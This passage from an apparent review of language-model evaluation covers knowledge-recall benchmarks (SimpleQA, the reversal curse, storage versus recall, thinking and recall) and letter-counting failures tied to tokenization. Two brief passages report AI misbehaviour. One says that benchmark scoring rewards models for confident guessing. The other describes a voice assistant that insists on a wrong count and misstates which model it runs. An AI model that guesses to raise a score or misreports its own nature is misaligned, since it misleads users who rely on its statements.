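One of those failures exposed a recurring error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A school with 67 classrooms of 66 students needs exactly 737 buses with 6 seats each. The model correctly calculated 737, then wrote that there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems of this kind and found that the model made the same mistake 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. A question with that failure rate would have about one chance in a thousand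 of passing 30 independent tries, so if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been a validator, the filter would almost certainly have removed such a question.

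## Knowledge recall

A recall probe asks for one fact, as in "Which is the largest continent on Earth?", and gives the model no passage to read or search tool to use. The model has to answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which hold whatever it has kept from its training text. This stored knowledge is called "parametric knowledge" because weights are also known as parameters. A correct answer shows that the fact is in the weights and that the model can produce it when asked directly. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because models often fail to produce facts that they hold.

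S1-Bench has seven knowledge subcategories. The geographic, historical, biographical and authorship questions link one named thing to another, such as *Hamlet* to Shakespeare. The questions on measurement units and scientific notation cover conventions, such as the symbol for oxygen. The geometry questions test recall least clearly, since a model that knows a trapezoid has four sides could work out that it has four angles.

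### What makes a fact easy

A fact is easy mainly because the training text repeats it often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a fact that is rarely repeated. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on Good-Turing estimation, which uses the share of items seen once to estimate how much a sample has missed. The symbol for oxygen must appear in the training text many thousands of times, in all sorts of sentences, so this lower bound on errors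 doesn't apply to it.

A question about an easy fact also needs a single correct answer, or the marking becomes a matter of opinion. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) therefore required one for each question in SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Their annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask which city or which company.

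Finally, the answer has to stay the same over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) allows facts that never change, such as the capital of France, and facts with a date in the question, such as who was US president in 1995. It also requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so the fact was probably in the model's training data.

### From filling blanks to short answers

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA, the first widely used recall probe. Language models of the time couldn't reliably answer questions, but some could fill in a missing word, so LAMA turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap and passes if the correct word ranks first. The larger version of BERT, a Google model trained to fill such gaps, passed on about 32% of the facts in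 LAMA's largest collection.

This procedure needs no judge and no extra training, but the answer must be a single token, which rules out "New York". The score also depends on how the sentence is worded. Jiang and colleagues (2020) raised BERT's score from 31% to almost 40% by searching for better sentences, so the original score had understated how many facts the model could recall. The score can also overstate recall. Poerner and colleagues (2020) found that BERT tended to predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name spoke Italian, which is often correct but isn't recall of a fact about that person.

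Once models could answer questions directly, evaluators moved to short-answer sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the answer can be any length. Wording seems to matter less for current models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compared two phrasings of each question across 13 models and found no significant effect.

### What "simple" means in SimpleQA

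By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy to show differences between the leading models, so Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA to replace them. The name refers to the form of its 4,326 questions, which are short and have one checkable answer, but the facts they ask for are obscure. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

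The questions are obscure by design. After writing a question, an annotator looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were correct, the annotator had to write a different question. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and it stayed only if the two answers matched. S1-Bench selected its questions in the opposite way, by dropping those that its validators got wrong.

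Low scores on SimpleQA therefore partly reflect how its questions were selected. When the benchmark was released, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7%. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, mistakenly presented these scores as a measure of the models' overall ability and later published a correction.

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have flaws such as ambiguous wording or conflicting reputable sources. These flaws distort the scores much less than they would on an easy set, where models make far fewer real errors.

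Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), balanced the topics and corrected reference answers. For numeric answers, they added an acceptable range, so 8,333 volunteers counts as correct when the reference answer is 8,282.

Cleaning made the set easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models got right. That step alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. Models score almost perfectly with search tools, so the questions are hard because models must answer them from memory.

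Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By 2026, however, some models declined to answer much more readily than others, which distorted comparisons of plain accuracy.

### Scoring declined answers

SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It has the third grade because a model that says "I don't know" has not recalled the fact but has not misled anyone either. The grade covers any response that neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer. Haas and colleagues also use it for responses that list several candidates without choosing one, so that a model can't gain by naming every possibility.

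Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model got right, and the share of attempted questions that it got right. If *c* is the fraction of all questions answered correctly and *a* the fraction attempted, this simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{1+a}$$

The F-score barely discourages guessing. Answering a question instead of declining raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified, so guessing would have helped whenever it had a better than 14% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a scoring rule that avoids it by giving one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus *p* points for a wrong answer.

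The choice of *p* can reverse a ranking. The table shows scores under two penalties, in points per 100 questions, for four of the models that Haas and colleagues tested.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Score with *p* = 1 | Score with *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
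| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

Claude Opus 4 has the fewest correct answers of the four models and the lowest F-score. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it moves ahead of GPT-4o, and once the penalty passes about 1.3, it also overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro and leads. With a penalty of 3, all four models score below zero, so answering "I don't know" to all 1,000 questions would score higher. The models weren't told about a penalty and might have declined more often if they had been.

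The AA-Omniscience Index from Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong answers in its main score, which runs from −100 to 100. A score of zero means a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. In the original evaluation, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and was one of three models above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1.

### Why scoring rules reward guessing

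Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring rules help explain why models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. Under right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" always earns zero, while a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

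Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. They doubt that adding a few special hallucination tests would help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Instead they propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question, along with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability *q* of being right then expects to score

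$$q-(1-q)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering raises the model's expected score exactly when its confidence, *q*, exceeds the target, *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) The question states the rule, so a model can adjust to it, and no single penalty has to suit every use.

The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it is less certain how far it explains the behaviour of actual models, because developers facing the same benchmarks have produced very different models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Training choices evidently matter a great deal, and a developer can accept a lower benchmark score to get fewer false statements.

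Epoch AI took the opposite approach to Kalai and colleagues for its leaderboard. Since August 2026, it has told models to give their single best guess on every question, in an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." It chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired its older scores.

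Instructing a model to guess suits a recall probe, because a model that declines to answer may well know the fact, and guessing brings out more of these facts. The resulting score doesn't show whether the model would admit ignorance to an ordinary user, which a penalty for wrong answers is meant to measure.

### Facts that come out in only one direction

The best-known failure to retrieve a stored fact is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to name A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". These facts could not have appeared in the other order elsewhere in the model's training data.

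In one version, the training sentences put the description before the name. GPT-3 got about 97% of the test questions right when they kept that order, but about 0.1% when they gave the name and asked for the description.

The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Few texts start from her name, so the model had much less training text for the second question. The curse disappears if the statement is in the prompt, where a model can easily reverse it.

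These results didn't show whether the model lacks a link from B to A or has one it can't use. Calderon and colleagues tested this with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Most models again did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse.

The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer unaided. That seems right, but choosing among four options is easier, and an association too weak to produce a name may still be enough to pick it out of a list.

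The reversal curse probably has little effect on S1-Bench. For example, "Who is the author of *Hamlet*?" starts from the play, and the training text must contain many sentences that do the same, as well as many that start from Shakespeare.

### How much models store but can't retrieve

WikiProfile also estimates more broadly how many facts models store but fail to recall. To test whether a fact is stored, Calderon and colleagues show the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it, without thinking first. It gets eight tries at each question, and the fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct. To count as known, the fact must pass the same threshold on four separate questions without the passage, two in the original order and two in reverse.

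GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of those. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and could recall 84.6% of those. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth but could recall only 63.3% of those.

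Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show that it has stored a fact, but it must answer all four questions correctly to show that it knows the fact. If it had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each task or question, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller. The definitions also can't easily explain the difference between popular and rare facts, because they are the same for both.

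Another weakness of the storage test is that a model might be able to guess the answer from a passage of about 100 words. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but they used a language model to find them, and it may have missed some. The figures of 95 to 98% are therefore probably slightly too high.

### Whether thinking helps recall

Thinking is clearly useful in a maths problem, where each step builds on the last, but it is less clear why it would help a model remember who wrote a play. The cleanest test is to ask a model the same questions with thinking switched on and off, since the weights stay the same.

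*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with and without thinking, using SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 template-based questions from EntityQuestions. It measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for up to 100 answers per question. This measure is much more lenient than acc@*k*. Thinking raised every model's score on both sets, and with many samples it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified.

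About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions ask for a single fact, and thinking helped with these about as much as with the more complex ones, so the gain did not come from breaking questions into steps. Gekhman and colleagues therefore looked for other explanations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They first replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler contains no information, but it lets the model do more computation before it answers. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered as well as the switch to thinking mode. Too much filler lowered accuracy, and on SimpleQA Verified the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

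With its own thinking, the model scored about 28% and 57%, so the filler accounts for most of the gain on a single try. Over many tries, the filler falls further short and the content of the thinking matters more. To test the content, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had recalled while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Giving this list to the same model with thinking off recovered most of the improvement in pass@*k*. Filler of similar length did much worse.

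When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name if it answered without thinking first. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to how one idea reminds people of related ones. In this example, the list may also help by ruling out nine wrong answers.

The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search-enabled model and compared thinking that contained at least one false fact with thinking that contained none. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 26.4% of the time after a false fact and 41.4% otherwise. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference. The gap shrank but did not disappear when they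 compared answers to the same question.

Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on questions in the original order, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Models designed for thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it. They recovered far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored, so thinking seems mainly to help models recall stored facts and only occasionally to infer new ones.

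All these questions are hard, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The easy questions in OptimalThinkingBench leave much less, but Aggarwal and colleagues still found small gains when they switched thinking on. Accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and from 97.4% to 99.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the questions are simple maths problems, so not all of the gain is better recall. Qwen3-1.7B also thought heavily, using more than 1,500 thinking tokens per question, and numeric answers tend to trigger extra thinking.

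In the experiments that change only the thinking, it improves recall on average, and these experiments are stronger evidence than the results that suggest harm. Calderon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which thinking raised hallucination rates. On S1-Bench, the three least accurate reasoning models averaged 76.7% on knowledge questions and 88.1% on reasoning questions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may make models forget facts. But these models differ from the validators in their training as well as in their thinking, so either could be responsible. More than half of the marks that the three models lost across the benchmark were also due to malformed responses.

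### What a wrong answer can mean

If a model names the wrong author for *Hamlet*, the fact may be missing from its weights. That is plausible for a very small model. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed the storage test on 85% of the WikiProfile facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed on 23%. It is very unlikely for a frontier model, because Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts from popular Wikipedia pages, and who wrote *Hamlet* is better known than most of those facts.

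A model that answers a recall question wrongly may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. An evaluator can check by asking again with more help, such as a passage that leads up to the fact, multiple-choice options, or thinking switched on. If the model then answers correctly again and again, it had probably stored the fact. A single correct answer is weak evidence, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

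A reasoning model can also mention the correct answer in its thinking but fail to give it as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to sort S1-Bench responses by whether the final answer was correct and what the thinking contained. In some of the failures, the thinking had included the correct answer. One model reached it but abandoned it after excessive checking, and another rejected it outright.

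Mentioning the correct answer in its thinking doesn't prove that the model retrieved the fact, because a list of five possible authors may include the right one by luck. If thinking can be turned off, the evaluator can ask the question repeatedly in both modes. If the answers are consistently correct with thinking off and often wrong with it on, the model can retrieve the fact and thinking is causing the errors.

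## Counting letters in words

A letter-counting question contains everything needed to answer it. Anyone who can read can find the three r's in "strawberry" by looking at the word, whereas saying who wrote *Hamlet* requires outside knowledge. Language models can't look at a word this way because their input consists of tokens. A model has to know from training which letters each token contains, and then count the ones that match.

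"How many r's are in strawberry?" became the best-known letter-counting question in 2024, when GPT-4o and other leading models got it wrong. Researchers still disagree about why models that could solve hard maths problems failed at it.

### From letters to tokens

Before a question reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer converts it into tokens. Most current models use tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Common words and parts of words become single tokens, while rare words break into several. Whole words would be a simpler unit, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that no vocabulary could contain them all because new terms appear constantly.

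The strawberry question then goes through these steps:

1. The tokenizer splits the word. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces "st", "raw" and "berry", according to Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*
2. It replaces each token with that token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so the number for "berry" gives no hint that the token has five letters.
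3. The model converts each number into an embedding, a long list of values that training has adjusted. Anything the model knows about the token's spelling comes from these values or from later parts of the network.
4. To answer correctly, the model needs to know that "st" contains no r, "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two.
5. It then has to add 0, 1 and 2.

Tokenizers differ in where they split words. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between 4 and 9 tokens, depending on the model. Two models can therefore need different spelling facts to answer the same question.

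One explanation for wrong answers is that the model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so it has no information about which letters "berry" contains. Another is that the model has this information but fails to count the letters correctly. Some researchers propose instead that the network computes the correct count and then overrides it before answering.

### Scores from 2024

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, drew 500 random English words and asked nine models four kinds of question about them. The models had to say how often a given letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a string such as "raw", how many letters the word has, and how many distinct letters it has. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, for comparison.

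| Model | Occurrences of a letter | Substring | Word length | Distinct letters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4 | 87.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| InternLM 2 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 21.8 | 67.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 46.6 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 1 | 41.2 | 50.8 | 26.0 | 4.4 | 38.6 |
| Phi 3 | 39.0 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 82.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 35.4 | 57.7 | 41.0 | 34.4 | 47.8 |
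| Llama 3 | 34.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 30.6 | 58.9 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 27.2 | 61.5 | 36.6 | 28.4 | 70.6 |

The answer to half of the substring questions is "yes", so guessing scores 50%, and two of the models did no better. Guessing is arguably a bigger problem in the first column, because Xu and Ma picked the letter at random from the word, and most letters in a word occur only once (seven of the ten in "strawberry" do). A model that always answered "1" would probably have beaten most of the nine models.

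Fu and colleagues tested eight models on a larger sample of 10,000 words. For each word, the model had to list every letter with its count, and a single wrong count made the whole answer wrong. The example in the prompt was "strawberry", with its three r's filled in. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half.

These scores and all the models in both studies are long out of date, but the experiments still help distinguish between the explanations.

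### Whether tokens hide the letters

Fu and colleagues found that models rarely reported letters that aren't in the word, which they would often do if tokens hid letters completely. The models also usually gave the right count for letters that occur once.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) put words into a sentence that was not about spelling and recorded the internal states of 16 open models as they processed it. They trained simple classifiers to identify letters from those states. In all 16 models, the classifiers identified a word's first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than guesses based on properties such as the word's length. About 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings.

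The classifiers' training data didn't include the test words, but it could have included some of the same tokens. A classifier that has learned that "blueberry" ends in y might get "strawberry" right by recognising the token "berry", without any more general knowledge of spelling. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have no information about the letters in a token.

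Xu and Ma tested whether tokenization causes the counting errors by making the tokenizer split the queried word into single letters ("s", "t", "r" and so on). The models counted no better, and some did worse, so Xu and Ma conclude that tokenization isn't the cause.

The experiment shows that seeing the letters isn't enough for a correct count, but tokenization could still be the reason the models never learned to count them. These models had learned almost entirely from ordinary tokens, so they had little practice at counting letters in any form, and a word split into ten tokens is an unusual input. Xu and Ma have a partial reply to this objection. The models could still judge whether a film review was positive when it arrived letter by letter, with only a small loss of accuracy. However, that task requires combining letters into words, which is a different skill from breaking words into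 letters to count them.

Tokens clearly matter for a related task, counting all the letters in a word. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, gave eight open models English words and random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers have few ready-made tokens for random strings, so they cut them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. If familiarity with a word helped, English should have been easier. Instead Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct length for 97% of the random strings and only 79% of the English words. (The smallest model in the same family did better on English.)

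Across all their tasks, models and settings, Larni and colleagues found a significant difference between English and random input in 25 of 197 comparisons, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. They also report that when models answered without thinking, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. The second result is weaker evidence because words with more tokens are usually also longer, whereas the comparison with random strings holds length constant.

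The effect seems to be smaller for counting one particular letter. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) compared models on a much larger set of character-level questions and found that how a word splits into tokens correlated only weakly with correct counts, while the word's length and the true count mattered more. But models did worse on questions about a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token, which apparently makes its position harder to identify than its presence.

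### Letters recognised but not added up

A failure to tally letters explains the results of Fu and colleagues better than letters being hidden inside tokens. They measured how strongly properties of a word correlate with errors, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The number of repeated letters had the strongest correlation, between 0.45 and 0.72 depending on the model, followed by word length at 0.40 to 0.59 and the number of tokens at 0.14 to 0.30. Models made errors about as often on common words as on rare ones.

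Most wrong answers were too high when the letter occurred once and too low when it occurred two or three times. Fu and colleagues suggest that models may tend to answer 0 or 1 because a given letter usually appears in a word once or not at all.

They also compared letters that occur twice in one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The error rates were similar. When the occurrences are in separate tokens, the model most likely fails at the addition, since models usually recognise a single occurrence in a token. Errors are more ambiguous when both occurrences are in one token, because a model might know that "berry" contains an r without knowing that it contains two, which would be a gap in its knowledge of spelling.

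The answer format may have helped the models recognise letters. A list with a separate entry for each letter makes the model partly spell the word as it answers, while a question about one letter does not. This could be one reason models seemed to know their letters well in this study but did so badly on Xu and Ma's first task.

### A correct count overridden

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) that small models often work out the right count internally but fail to output it. They tested open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to give the number as its next token.

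Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to nearly every question, and the base versions of Llama spread their answers almost evenly regardless of the word. Versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%, and larger models had the same problem.

Datta and colleagues then trained classifiers on the internal states, as Acharya and colleagues did. At the last token of the word, the classifiers identified the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, the successive stages of processing in the network, even when the model's answer was wrong. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost between those two points.

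Datta and colleagues converted the model's state at each layer into probabilities for the possible answers. In the last layers, the gap between the model's wrong answer and the correct one widened. The final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and by about 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. They describe this as late components suppressing the correct answer.

The widening gap is weaker evidence for the override explanation than it seems, because Datta and colleagues measured it only on questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to come out ahead by the end. The gap would also widen if the model favored neither answer until late and then defaulted to one such as "1". A separate experiment gives the override explanation some support. When the researchers transferred activity in one part of Qwen2.5-3B's last layer from one prompt to another, it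 consistently pushed the model away from the correct answer.

Most of the argument still depends on the classifiers detecting a count rather than something correlated with it. Datta and colleagues kept the test words separate from the training words so that a classifier could not memorise answers, but it could still learn a shortcut that also works on new words.

### Shortcuts in counting tests

Word length is one such shortcut. Longer words have more room for repeated letters, so in a set with equal numbers of each answer, the words with high counts tend to be long. The first test by Acharya and colleagues had this flaw, and word length alone predicted 43.9% of the counts, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer.

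They therefore compared each model with a word-only baseline, the best prediction possible from simple properties of the question, such as the word's length and the letter asked about. On the first version of the test, the internal states of only 2 of the 16 models gave better predictions than this baseline. (These results are for classifiers reading the internal states, and the models' own answers are a separate matter.)

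Matching the word lengths left two other shortcuts in place. About half of the questions with the answer 3 were about the letter e, so the letter alone predicted 46% of the answers. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted 59%, since each letter in a word with no repeats has a count of 1.

If longer words have higher answers, a model can pass a letter-counting test without counting the letter in question. Suppose a test asks for the o's in "dog", the a's in "cart", the t's in "butter", the s's in "lesson", the e's in "difference" and the e's in "refreshment". The answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. A rule that gives 1 for words of up to four letters, 2 for words of five to eight letters and 3 for longer words gets every question right.

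The following six questions are better:

| Letter asked about | Answer is 1 | Answer is 2 | Answer is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | puppet | letter | degree |
| t | puppet | letter | tattle |

Every word has six letters, exactly four of them distinct, and each letter asked about has each answer once. A rule based on word length, the amount of repetition or the letter asked about now gets a third of the questions right, the same as guessing. The list is still far too short, since anyone who has seen the answers can remember that "puppet" goes with 1.

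Acharya and colleagues built their balanced version the same way, with 792 questions on words of six to nine letters. The word-only baseline dropped from 61% on the length-matched version to 40%. It stayed above guessing because the letters a word contains still partly predict the count. With three worked examples in the prompt, the internal states of 14 of the 16 models now beat the baseline, and with no examples all 16 did.

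The networks therefore hold some information about letter counts, but less than the 80% figure suggests. The best result on the balanced version was about 66%, which is 26 points above the baseline. Datta and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with a word-only baseline or match word lengths, so an unknown part of their 80% comes from shortcuts.

Acharya and colleagues also found that, on the balanced questions, the classifiers were about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers, in small and large models alike. That gap is consistent with the override explanation, but the classifiers had learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the models had seen three. It seems more likely that these small models only partly form a count, and often give a default answer instead, than that they complete the count and then discard it.

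The same shortcuts can inflate the scores of models that answer in words. The answer to the S1-Bench question about the letter "y" in "yes" is 1, so a model that always answers "1" gets it right. To detect counting, an evaluator needs questions with other answers, for both short and long words.

### Spelling the word out

All the small models in the study by Datta and colleagues had to answer in one step. A model that can write before answering can split the task into easier steps. Once it has written "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter is a separate piece of the text, and the model can go through them and note each r. The running total is also in the text, so the network doesn't have to hold it internally.

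Xu and Ma found that this kind of reasoning helped more reliably than extra training or examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's scores on the four tasks rose from between 82% and 92% to nearly 100% when it reasoned before answering. Giving it single-letter tokens had not produced a similar gain, which suggests that spelling out a word helps because the model keeps a step-by-step tally.

A model can go wrong in both spelling and counting. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a model's reasoning on the strawberry question. The model first guesses that the word has eight letters, then misspells it as "s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r" and so counts nine. It recounts several times and suggests that the question might mean the word without its y. This checking eventually leads it to list all ten letters correctly.

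A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells "seventeen" correctly, then insists that it has three e's when it has four. The voice mode claimed to be running GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but didn't in this case.

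A model can also avoid counting by writing a program. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in coding solved the tasks perfectly when told to answer with Python code but often failed when they answered in ordinary language. The program works on individual characters, so the model only has to copy the word and call a counting function. A correct answer obtained this way shows coding skill but is not evidence that the model can count letters without a program.

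### Letter counting in 2026

Larni and colleagues tested two recent open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with thinking switched on and off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with four examples in the prompt, averaged over English words and random strings. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another.

| Task | Qwen3.6, thinking off | Qwen3.6, thinking on | Gemma 4, thinking off | Gemma 4, thinking on |
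|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a word | 98.0 | 100 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Recognise a palindrome | 95.2 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Calculate edit distance | 32.8 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 39.5 |

Even without thinking, both models count the letters in a word better than GPT-4o did in 2024, though they were tested on a different set of words and were given examples to follow. The remaining errors are small. For example, Gemma 4 counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10.

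Thinking made less difference than the 2024 results suggest, partly because scores were already high. It helped more on the hardest words. On English words of six or more tokens, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy was 75% for models with thinking on and 46% for models with it off, although the two groups of models were not identical. Turning thinking on hardly changed Gemma 4's scores on most tasks. Larni and colleagues take this to mean that its thinking added nothing useful, but the scores would also stay about the same if the model wrote very little when thinking was on.

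When the prompt included examples, thinking made Qwen3.6 worse at identifying palindromes, mostly because the model rejected more real ones. Without examples, thinking improved its score from 91.9% to 95.5%, so thinking alone can't be the cause. The examples give answers without reasoning, which may have disrupted the model's normal thinking.

Larni and colleagues did not test the leading closed models or ask how often a given letter occurs in a word. Current frontier models very likely count letters in ordinary words almost perfectly when they reason before answering, since GPT-4o could already do so in 2024 and a 27-billion-parameter open model now gets every word length right.

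Language models' success at counting the r's in "strawberry" is no evidence that they can count letters in general. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the leading models answered this question correctly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on small variations of it. Gemini, for example, answered incorrectly when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. These were a handful of hand-picked examples, so they give no error rate. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, in which case a model can answer "3" from memory. Made-up words and deliberate misspellings are better tests of whether a model can count.

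### What to infer from a miscount

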